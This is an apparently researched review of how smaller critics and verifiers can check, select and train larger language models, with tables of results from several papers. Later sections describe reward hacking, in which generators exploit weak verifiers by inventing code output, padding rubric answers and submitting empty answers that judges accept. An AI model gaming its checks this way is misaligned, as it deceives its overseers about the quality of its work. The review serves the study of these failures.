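The comparison of critiques is also hard to interpret at one attempt. There is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst should be the same, but their IFEval scores range from 68.3% to 73.8%. Either the selection worked differently from the paper's description, or chance can move these scores by several points.

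### Does the content of the comment matter?

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) separated the effect of a comment on a draft from the effect of knowing whether the draft is right. It tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24, and in graph colouring it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. Blocksworld required a plan for rearranging blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld was the same task with disguised names for the actions and conditions.

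For each task, they used a program that could check any answer without error. In some runs, its feedback to GPT-4 was only that the answer was wrong, and in others it described one or all of the errors. In the last two rows of the table, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the original question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

| Method | Game of 24 (%) | Graph colouring (%) | Blocksworld (%) | Mystery Blocksworld (%) |
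|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program reports only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program describes the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program describes every error | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Up to 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

In three of the four tasks, describing the errors had almost no effect. Most of the improvement came from making many attempts and using a program to identify a correct one. Fresh attempts also take less compute, because GPT-4 doesn't have to process a growing record of failed attempts.

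The exception is Blocksworld, where describing the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above what 25 fresh attempts achieved. The same kind of comment had no effect in Mystery Blocksworld, although the underlying problems were the same. Perhaps a comment helps only when the generator is competent enough in the subject to act on it.

Self-criticism lowered accuracy in three tasks. In a separate test on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, and its comments often described connections that didn't exist. A revision loop with a critic like this discards correct answers and continues from worse ones.

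These results make it less likely that a small critic's comments explain the gains in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, since even perfect comments often added nothing beyond a perfect verdict. But GPT-4 is an old model, and two newer experiments found that the content of the comments did matter.

In one test in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, an 8-billion-parameter generator received the true verdict on every draft, and only the comment varied. On hard maths problems, comments from an untrained model of the same size added 5.2 percentage points over a fixed sentence saying that the solution appeared to be incorrect, and comments from a trained verifier added another 3.2. This is good evidence that comments can contain useful information, although the verifier was not small.

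The effect was larger in *CriticGEC* (2026), a paper on correcting Chinese grammar. A trained critic's full comments raised the score on one test from 19.0 to 46.4 out of 100. When the critic could only report that a correction was right or wrong, the generator made many more unnecessary changes. An untrained 8-billion-parameter critic made the results worse than having no critic. The trained critic had probably learned what counts as an error on the test, which the generator could not have worked out from a verdict of right or wrong.

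### Knowing when to revise

A system can avoid spoiling good drafts by revising only those that a verifier rejects. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of which drafts to revise matters. Their small models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, are the generators, so the experiment does not test small critics of larger models.

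Each generator first learned to criticise and correct its own mistakes. The training examples came from showing the generator one of its wrong solutions beside a correct one and asking it to explain the errors. Only explanations that then led it to the right answer were kept. At test time, the generator did not see the correct solution, and a separate verifier decided which drafts it should revise.

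The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that Gemma-7B solved. The same trained model wrote the revisions in every row except the first.

| Which drafts to revise | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3 |
| Those rejected by a verifier trained from Gemma-7B | 36.7 |
| Those rejected by GPT-4 | 42.5 |
| Those that the answer key shows to be wrong | 47.4 |

The generator could gain 11 points by repairing its mistakes, but gained less than half a point with its own verifier. Training the reviser on more examples helped only when the verifier was strong.

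A poor verifier can make revision lower accuracy. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using GPT-3.5 to decide when to revise lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 31.5%. A verifier trained from the Llama model left accuracy almost unchanged at 42.8%, even though it had a lower F1 score than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 probably flagged many correct drafts for revision. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues had chosen the trained verifier's confidence threshold to maximize final accuracy on separate problems, which would have limited harmful revisions.

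A small critic paired with a larger generator is likely to have the same difficulty, because small models often reject correct answers to problems they can't solve themselves. Suppose the critic accepts 90% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones, and the generator revises the rejected drafts, fixing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 30% of the right ones. Accuracy rises by 9 points if half of the original drafts are right, but falls by 0.6 points if 90% are right.

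### Training a smaller critic

Training can overcome some of these problems. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* builds on the observation that a model often can't find the flaw in a solution unless it is given a correct one for comparison. The method uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the problem, the draft and a correct solution, while the student gets only the problem and the draft. The student writes a comment, and training moves the probability it gives to each next word towards the teacher's. A second part of the training rewards correct verdicts.

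Having the student practise on its own comments mattered. Training it to copy the teacher's finished comments did not help, and rewarding it for correct verdicts alone helped only slightly.

The main test allowed up to 20 rounds of revision on maths problems that the generator, Qwen3-8B, solved less than a fifth of the time. The generator solved 26.4% of them with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4% with a trained 8-billion-parameter one. Both results were better than the 17.8% solved by Qwen3-32B, a model four times the generator's size, but Qwen3-32B had only one attempt at each problem. Before training, the verifiers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were no better than the generator checking itself.

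This comparison is the best evidence here for a small critic because it holds the generator and the number of rounds fixed. However, it measures the combined effect of verdicts and comments. The test that separated them used only the 8-billion-parameter verifier, so some of the smaller verifier's benefit may come from its verdicts stopping the loop at the right time.

The trained verifier's comments could still be confused. In one example, a generator calculated that a watch had been running for 140 hours. The verifier stated that 140 was wrong, calculated the correct time as 140 hours, and then looked for the error elsewhere.

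Revision also did better than fresh attempts when both methods had the same number of answers and the same verifier, whereas Stechly and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The exception was a generator that had received further reinforcement learning only on its first answers. It had never been trained to use feedback, and it did better with fresh attempts. Whether critiques are worth writing therefore depends partly on how the generator was trained.

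### Teaching the generator to manage without the critic

Running a critic for every answer is slow, so two of these papers also use comments to train the generator. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* uses a method called on-policy critique distillation:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question, and the weak model comments on each.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the comment.
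3. The system keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
4. The strong model trains to behave without the comment as it would with it.

The last step compares two versions of the strong model on its original answer, one token at a time. The teacher can see the comment and the student can't. Suppose a draft of the kennel problem has reached "21 kilograms a day". Without a comment, the model might have an 80% chance of stopping there and a 20% chance of multiplying by 7. After the comment that the question asks about a week, the chances might be 10% and 90%. The training penalty at this point is:

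0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 1.36

It falls to zero when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher. After each round, the updated model writes new answers and the critic comments on them.

With Phi-4-mini as the critic, Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, and was still close to 68.7% at the end of training. For scientific reasoning, a 1.7-billion-parameter critic helped train a 4-billion-parameter generator. Accuracy on 121 held-out GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best of ten checkpoints, but that checkpoint was chosen using the same 121 questions. The ten checkpoints averaged 40.5%, and the last one scored 39.3%.

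The paper presents this as a way to supervise a model when reliable labels are unavailable. But the third step filters the revised answers by whether they are correct, so the weak critic is not the only source of supervision. Some of the gain may come from this filter, which favours questions that the strong model can get right on a second attempt. A fair test would apply the same filter to revisions written without a critic, or with a fixed request to try again, but the paper does not report one.

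*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* instead trains the generator inside the loop and keeps the verifier fixed. The generator writes a draft, receives comments and revises, and reinforcement learning rewards it if the final answer matches the known one. The experiment began with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning.

After this training, the accuracy of the generator's first drafts, written before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on a harder set that the original model had never solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of extra steps brought no improvement. The generator may have improved because it learned to look for the kinds of mistakes that the comments often described.

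Most of this effect did not depend on a well-trained verifier. Across both sets of problems, first-draft accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the generator critiqued its own work during training. The gap was wider after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with self-critique. The verifier had as many parameters as the generator, so it is still unclear whether a smaller one would do as well.

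### Short programs as critics

A critic can also be ordinary code. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) used large models to write short Python functions that check answers for particular faults. The large model was first given examples of GPT-4.1's answers, each marked right or wrong, and generated several sets of functions. Over 20 rounds, it then rewrote the functions using examples of answers that a set had misclassified. The final sets contained one to six functions.

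GPT-4.1 then had to run at least one of these functions on its draft before giving a final answer. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. It also rose from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME (four more problems out of 60), from 39.0% to 42.9% on programming problems, and from 61.7% to 63.3% on tasks that require a series of function calls. The large gain on IFBench makes sense because a program can easily count words or check a format and report exactly what is wrong.

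These gains are probably overstated. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the functions by how well they judged labelled answers to the benchmark's problems, and do not describe a separate set of problems for the final test. They also do not compare the functions with a plain instruction to check the draft again.

A further problem with the AIME result is that the best set for AIME includes a function that compares the draft's answer with a "reference answer". If the system fills in that field from the answer key, the function reveals whether the draft is right. If the field is empty, the function rejects every draft.

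Other functions rely on coarse heuristics like those that Cobbe and colleagues suspected in their verifiers. One AIME function rejects any solution that contains the word "try" at least 12 times, and one for programming problems checks for words such as "maybe" and "probably". How well such heuristics work can depend heavily on which model wrote the answer. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the functions written by GPT-5.4 to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead of GPT-4.1, the functions' F1 score fell only from 80.1 to 74.8 on AIME, but from 85.1 to 49.7 on the function-calling tasks.

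## Training a large model on a small verifier's scores

A critic's comments can help train a generator, and so can a plain score used as the reward in reinforcement learning. One round of training has four steps:

1. The generator writes several answers to each problem.
2. The verifier scores them.
3. The system compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the generator's weights to make the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

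GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, carries out the third step by subtracting the average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the generator writes four answers to the kennel problem, and the verifier gives the one right answer a score of 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets a training weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong answers, the two accepted answers each get +1 and the other two get −1, so training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the right answer. If the verifier accepts all four or none, every weight is zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem.

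Many systems also penalise the trained model for drifting from the starting model. Without a penalty, the trained model could come to write only the kind of answer that scores best. The usual penalty averages ln(trained model's probability / starting model's probability) over the trained model's answers. If the starting model writes a particular answer 1% of the time and the trained model always writes it, the penalty is ln(100), or about 4.6. If the trained model writes it half of the time and keeps its other answers in their original proportions, the penalty is about 1.6.

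### A small classifier as the reward

In 2022, Perez and colleagues searched automatically for questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. A 280-billion-parameter model wrote the questions, and a second copy of it, prompted to act as a chatbot, replied. A 1.4-billion-parameter classifier, trained on conversations that people had labelled, then estimated the probability r that the reply was offensive. The experiment trained the question writer with a reward of −ln(1 − r), which is 0.7 when r is 50% and 4.6 when r is 99%, and left the chatbot unchanged.

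Before reinforcement learning, Perez and colleagues finetuned the question writer on questions that had already exposed a fault. They then tried three strengths of drift penalty. The table shows how often the classifier labeled the chatbot's replies offensive and how varied the questions were.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (%) | Distinct three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.7 | 70.5 |
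| Finetuned model | 8.7 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| People trying to expose faults | 11.7 | 69.1 |

With the strongest penalty, the model's questions exposed faults slightly more often than people's did, but were somewhat less varied. Weakening the penalty tripled the success rate, but the model achieved this mostly by repeating similar questions. In the run with a 42.3% success rate, 78% of the questions contained the same word. A thousand versions of one successful question are little more useful than a few for finding faults to fix.

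The success rates are also less certain than they look, because the classifier that supplied the reward also measured success. It classified 84.5% of labelled test conversations correctly, so part of the rise could come from harmless replies that it misclassified. Since only one classifier supplied the reward, we can't tell whether a larger one would have worked better.

The experiment shows that a small model's score can strongly change the behaviour of a model 200 times its size. But it did not test reasoning or question answering, and recognising an offensive reply probably takes much less ability than finding a flaw in a proof.

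OpenAI made a similar choice in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The largest generator had 175 billion parameters, while the reward model had 6 billion and learned from people's rankings of answers. The score again predicts what people prefer, and results from WebGPT's reward models suggested that small models do this almost as accurately as large ones.

### Small checkers that have the correct answer

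For maths and science problems with known answers, the reward usually comes from a program that compares the generator's final answer with the answer key. These programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one written in an unexpected form, such as "1/2" when the key has 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* reports that these programs recognise 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science.

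A small language model can correct some of the mistakes made by a program that checks answers. The review describes TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers the program has rejected. Using TinyV during training raised the generator's final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points, and each training step took 6% longer. Another system that combined a program with a model raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but training took 25.7% longer.

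More accurate checking did not always improve training much. The answer checker xVerify is far more accurate than a widely used checking program, but using it instead in training added only 0.8 points. The program already recognises about nine in ten right answers in mathematics, so a better checker can add little there, though it has more room to help in science.

### How much does the verifier's size matter?

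The clearest comparison of verifier sizes in training comes from *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a generator to answer questions about long documents. The generator received a reward of 2 for a correct final answer, 1 for using the right format, and at most 1 more for the passages it quoted from the document while reasoning.

A small language model calculates this extra score without judging the answer. It measures how hard each quoted passage is to predict, using the average of −ln(probability) over the passage's tokens. It does this once with the question and document in view and once without them:

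score = 1 − difficulty with the document / difficulty without it

In one example, a passage of common knowledge scored 0.38 because the verifier could partly predict it anyway, while a passage containing a random identifier the question asked for scored 0.91.

Any exact quotation is easier to predict when the document is in context, so irrelevant passages also get some credit. But in tests that placed relevant and irrelevant passages in the same document, the relevant ones always scored higher.

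Yu and colleagues trained two generators with verifiers of three sizes. The table shows scores on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions where guessing would score about 25%. In the first row, the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

| Verifier | 4-billion generator | 8-billion generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 35.1 | 34.6 |
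| 4 billion parameters | 35.4 | 36.2 |
| 32 billion parameters | 36.1 | 36.8 |

For the 8-billion-parameter generator, a verifier half its size added 3.4 points, and one four times its size added 4.0. Some of this gain could have come from the instruction to quote the document, which the generator in the first row did not receive. But when Yu and colleagues gave that instruction without the extra score, the result was only 31.8, so the score itself seems to have helped.

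The differences between verifiers are less certain. One trained generator scored between 35.8 and 37.8 when tested three times with different random seeds. The largest verifier's 0.6-point advantage over the middle one could therefore easily be chance. Scores would probably vary more across separate training runs.

The scoring formula mattered at least as much as the verifier's size. When the score was the difference between the two difficulties instead of their ratio, the 8-billion-parameter generator reached 32.4, slightly less than with no verifier. Yu and colleagues found that using the difference encouraged the generator to quote long or obscure passages.

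LongR is good evidence that a small model can provide a useful extra reward. However, most of the reward came from the answer key, which limited the damage the verifier's mistakes could do.

### Why noise need not stop learning

When the verifier supplies the whole reward, it will reward some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Training can still work, depending on how often the verifier makes each kind of error.

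Suppose the verifier gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected answers 0. A right answer then earns TPR on average, and a wrong answer earns FPR. The difference between them is called Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

If the generator is right with probability p, the average reward over all its answers is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives:

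- right answers: (1 − p) × J above the average
- wrong answers: p × J below the average

If J is positive, training therefore makes right answers more likely on average, even when most accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the verifier from earlier sections, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, scores answers to a problem that the generator gets right 10% of the time. Rejection sampling can reach at most 25% accuracy on this problem. The average reward is 0.36, and right answers score 0.54 above that on average, while wrong ones score 0.06 below. Training therefore shifts the generator towards right answers, which also raises the share of accepted answers that are right in the next round.

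Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this argument to the whole course of training. In the simplest version of their model of GRPO, accuracy on a problem changes at the rate:

change in p per step = η × J × p² × (1 − p)² / σ

Here η sets the size of each training step, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything else on the right is positive, so accuracy rises towards 100% if J is above zero and falls towards zero if J is below zero. If J is exactly zero, accuracy does not change systematically. Noise that leaves the sign of J unchanged affects how fast the generator learns, but not its final accuracy.

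The formula also implies that noise slows learning most on hard problems. With the example verifier, learning is 61% as fast as with a perfect verifier when p is 0.5, but 38% as fast when p is 0.1.

These results depend on several assumptions. The reward must be 0 or 1, and the verifier's errors must be random, with one fixed error rate for all right answers and one for all wrong answers. The generator must sometimes be right, because there is nothing to reinforce when p is zero. Training must take small steps and have no drift penalty.

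With a drift penalty, noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing progress. Accuracy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point closer to the starting accuracy. Many systems use such a penalty, including the one built by Perez and colleagues.

To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python programs and randomly changed the verdicts of the tests that supplied the reward. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the results after two passes through the training problems.

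| TPR (%) | FPR (%) | J | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 60 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The direction of change matched the prediction, and even a J slightly below zero ruined the model. The runs were too short to show whether the noisier ones would have caught up.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 also suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. The formula offers an explanation, since σ at the starting accuracy is about 0.19 when the verifier rejects 70% of right answers and 0.44 when it accepts 70% of wrong ones. Learning should therefore begin more than twice as fast in the first case.

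### Random and systematic errors

Two papers seem to disagree about how much noise training can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that it can tolerate quite a lot, while Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that noise caused large losses.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with a reward based on the share of tests that each program passed. The model wrote 16 programs each time it attempted a problem, and with a fixed probability the researchers reversed the test results for all 16. Without reversals, training raised the average validation score from 0.487 to 0.890. With reversals up to 20% of the time, the score stayed within 0.01 of that, and at 30% it was 0.02 lower. At 40%, the best score fell from 0.900 to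 0.817. The study used only 90 validation problems and a few runs at each reversal rate, so the true loss at 20% could be as large as 0.03.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems, using an answer key made up of wrong answers the same model had produced. The model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of competition problems than it did when trained with the correct key. When allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

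The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly tested different amounts of noise. Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong. The kind of noise also differed in an important way.

The random reversals change each time the generator attempts a problem, so they tend to cancel out. With a 30% chance of reversal, J is 0.4 on every problem. An error in the answer key, however, is the same on every attempt. If 30% of the key is wrong, J is 1 on the other 70% of problems, but on the rest it is zero or negative, because the right answer never matches the key and some wrong answers do. More training on those problems only makes the generator more likely to give the key's wrong answer.

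In this experiment, the model could also find those wrong answers easily, since it had produced them itself. During training, it earned rewards 149% higher on average with the wrong key than with the right one.

Zhu and Kang tried five modified versions of GRPO with an answer key that was half wrong, and none consistently did better than the original. One version corrects for a known error rate, but it assumes the errors are random, so even the true error rate was not enough to make it work.

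Ordinary human errors in training data also hurt performance, even in large models. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 62% of a random sample of 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than when trained on a corrected version.

Models also differ in how much random noise in the rewards they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions affected, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% affected.

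A verifier's mistakes can also depend on what the answer looks like. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding deliberate mistakes to a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. They trained generators with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters.

When the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, training was slower but reached about the same accuracy as with the perfect checker. The generator first learned to avoid that format and then improved normally. Moderate random errors had a similar effect on training speed and final accuracy.

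Accepting certain wrong answers was more harmful. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, the generator soon produced near misses almost every time it was wrong. By about the 50th training step, nearly every answer earned the same reward, and progress stopped. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the generator learned to write code followed by an invented output.

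The false positive rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers, because training made those answers more common. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse. A checker that accepted them on both sides had a higher error rate but only stopped progress early.

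Small verifiers are likely to make systematic mistakes, such as rejecting right answers to problems they can't solve. Such a verifier's J could be well above zero on average but negative on the hard problems, where the generator most needs to improve.

### Training on a 4-billion-parameter verifier

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with a language model, which read each generated program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The model's input included the expected outputs, which made the task easier than judging a program with no reference, but the model still had to work out what the code would do. The generator was again Qwen3-8B.

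| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Training on the scores of the 4-billion-parameter verifier, half the generator's size, achieved at most about half of the possible gain. After that peak, the generator's real performance declined while the verifier's scores kept rising, a sign of over-optimisation.

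Some of the gain may not have come from judging the code. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the test results half of the time, the reward carried no information about whether a program worked, yet the best score still averaged 0.599. Learning to finish in the right format could explain much of that improvement, because early answers often ran out of space before finishing and there was still a penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code.

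Both language models recognised over 90% of the true passes, but the smaller one had lower precision. This fits the finding that false acceptances are especially harmful. However, there was only one training run with each verifier, and Plesner and colleagues measured the verifiers' errors on different programs, so we can't be sure that precision caused the gap.

Size may not have been the deciding factor either. The 30-billion-parameter model was a later version than the 4-billion-parameter one, and it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. It needs far more memory than the smaller model, but probably no more computation per token. A developer who wants a small verifier mainly to save computation might do better with a model of this kind.

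A verifier below some minimum accuracy may do more harm than good. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the generator worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In VerifyBench, Qwen3-4B scored at least 92% when it could see the correct answer and below 81% when it couldn't. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model of this size may need to see the correct answers to be accurate enough to train a generator.

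### Would any reward have worked?

An improvement after training doesn't prove that the verifier's judgements caused it. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were right, raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more.

If training on a small verifier's scores had raised accuracy by 25 points over the untrained model, the verifier would have added 3.6 points over random rewards. Comparing the result only with the untrained model would therefore greatly overstate the verifier's contribution.

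Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. One explanation is that the training method strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to suit these problems. Another is that the model had memorised some of the problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third is that strong models in general can benefit from random rewards.

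The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

The same research had reported that training on wrong answers helped almost as much as training on right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After they removed these answers, training on the remaining wrong ones did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its final answer in a box.

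Random rewards and rewards for format alone are therefore useful controls for any experiment that trains on a verifier's scores. Rad and colleagues in effect included a random-reward control, since a J of zero means the reward carries no information about correctness. Their model gained 0.6 points in that case and 8.0 with perfect rewards, so nearly all of the improvement came from the test results. Yu and colleagues controlled for the format and for the instruction to quote, but did not report a run that gave the quoted passages random scores. It is therefore unclear how much of the smallest verifier's 1.8-point gain with the 8-billion-parameter generator depended on which passages the verifier preferred.

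## When the larger model learns to exploit the verifier

Every verifier makes mistakes, and both selection and training favour the answers it mistakenly scores too highly. Suppose a verifier gives longer solutions slightly higher scores because the longer solutions in its training data were usually more careful. Best-of-N will then pick long solutions more often, and reinforcement learning will make the generator write longer ones. At first the solutions improve. Eventually they become far longer than anything in the verifier's training data, and extra length no longer indicates a more careful solution. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

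Random error alone has a milder effect. Suppose a score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. The score exaggerates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers still tend to be better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that an actual decline in quality comes mainly from answers unlike those the verifier trained on, as in the example of length.

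### The curves of 2022

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more judgements than people can supply, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons and used them as the verifiers. The main generator had 1.2 billion parameters and answered general requests, so the experiment concerned which answers people prefer rather than which are correct.

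The researchers measured how far optimisation had moved the generator using the same quantity as the drift penalty in the previous section. If d is the square root of that drift, the true score, counted from the starting model's, was close to:

- best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the verifier's errors offset that gain. For best-of-N, the drift depends only on the number of samples and equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at a d of 2, which takes about 147 samples, and returns to its starting level at a d of 4, which takes about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

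Larger verifiers had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every verifier size. This suggests that a small verifier can guide early training nearly as well as a larger one, but that training has to stop sooner.

The amount of training data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, verifiers of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found an explicit formula for the effect of verifier size but not for the effect of data.

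Gao and colleagues found that a verifier was no easier for a larger generator to exploit than for a smaller one. They paired a 12-million-parameter verifier with generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, 100 and 500 times its size. The larger generator gained less because it started from a higher level, but both reached their best true score at almost the same drift, with almost the same gap between the verifier's score and the true score. However, the experiment covered only two generator sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a verifier.

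### Training on checklists

A newer experiment again found that the generator's size made little difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei et al. (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question had its own rubric, a checklist of points a good answer should satisfy, and the reward depended on how many the verifier credited. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which is weak but not necessarily small, since OpenAI has not published its size.

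Every 25 training steps, the researchers had a panel of three frontier models check the points that the verifier had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. At the first check, about 39% of the new credits were wrong. By the end of training, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points for all three generators, although the panel gave the larger ones higher scores.

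Some of the rise may reflect the order of learning rather than exploitation. If a generator learns the easy, genuine points first, the verifier's mistakes will make up more of the points left to gain. But the answers also got worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter generator's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger verifier, between 15% and 21% of the new credits were wrong, and the share did not grow. The improvement in the HealthBench score also lasted. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited a point when the answer satisfied only part of it, implied it without stating it, or mentioned the general topic but not the specific claim.

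A good verifier for this task may not need to be very large. On answers the generator wrote before training, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical points, compared with 92.1% for GPT-OSS-120B and 82.9% for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B but agreed on only 61.9%, and 37% of all its verdicts were wrong acceptances. GPT-OSS-20B might be a good small verifier for the 32-billion-parameter generator, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not use it in training.

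Even the stronger verifier did not ensure better answers. With the checklist, the panel preferred the trained generator's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions, but without it, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained generator's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for including something, so adding material usually raised the score. A more accurate verifier cannot fix this, because the fault is in the checklists' criteria.

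### Accepting empty and wrong answers

A verifier can do well on ordinary answers and still fail badly on strange ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes tests in which language models used as answer checkers were given text with no solution in it, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. None of these models is small, but the review reports that larger judges were not reliably safer.

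Verifiers that write out their reasoning seem especially vulnerable. Simple patterns fooled them in up to 77.9% of cases, even after training for the task, while discriminative verifiers, which only return a score, resisted these patterns well. That is encouraging for small verifiers, many of which are discriminative. However, the paper on TinyV, the small answer checker in the previous section, does not report how often it accepts wrong answers.

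Reinforcement learning can find such weaknesses without anyone looking for them. In one experiment in the review, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly because the generator learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. In another experiment, 94% of a generator's outputs became the same meaningless phrase.

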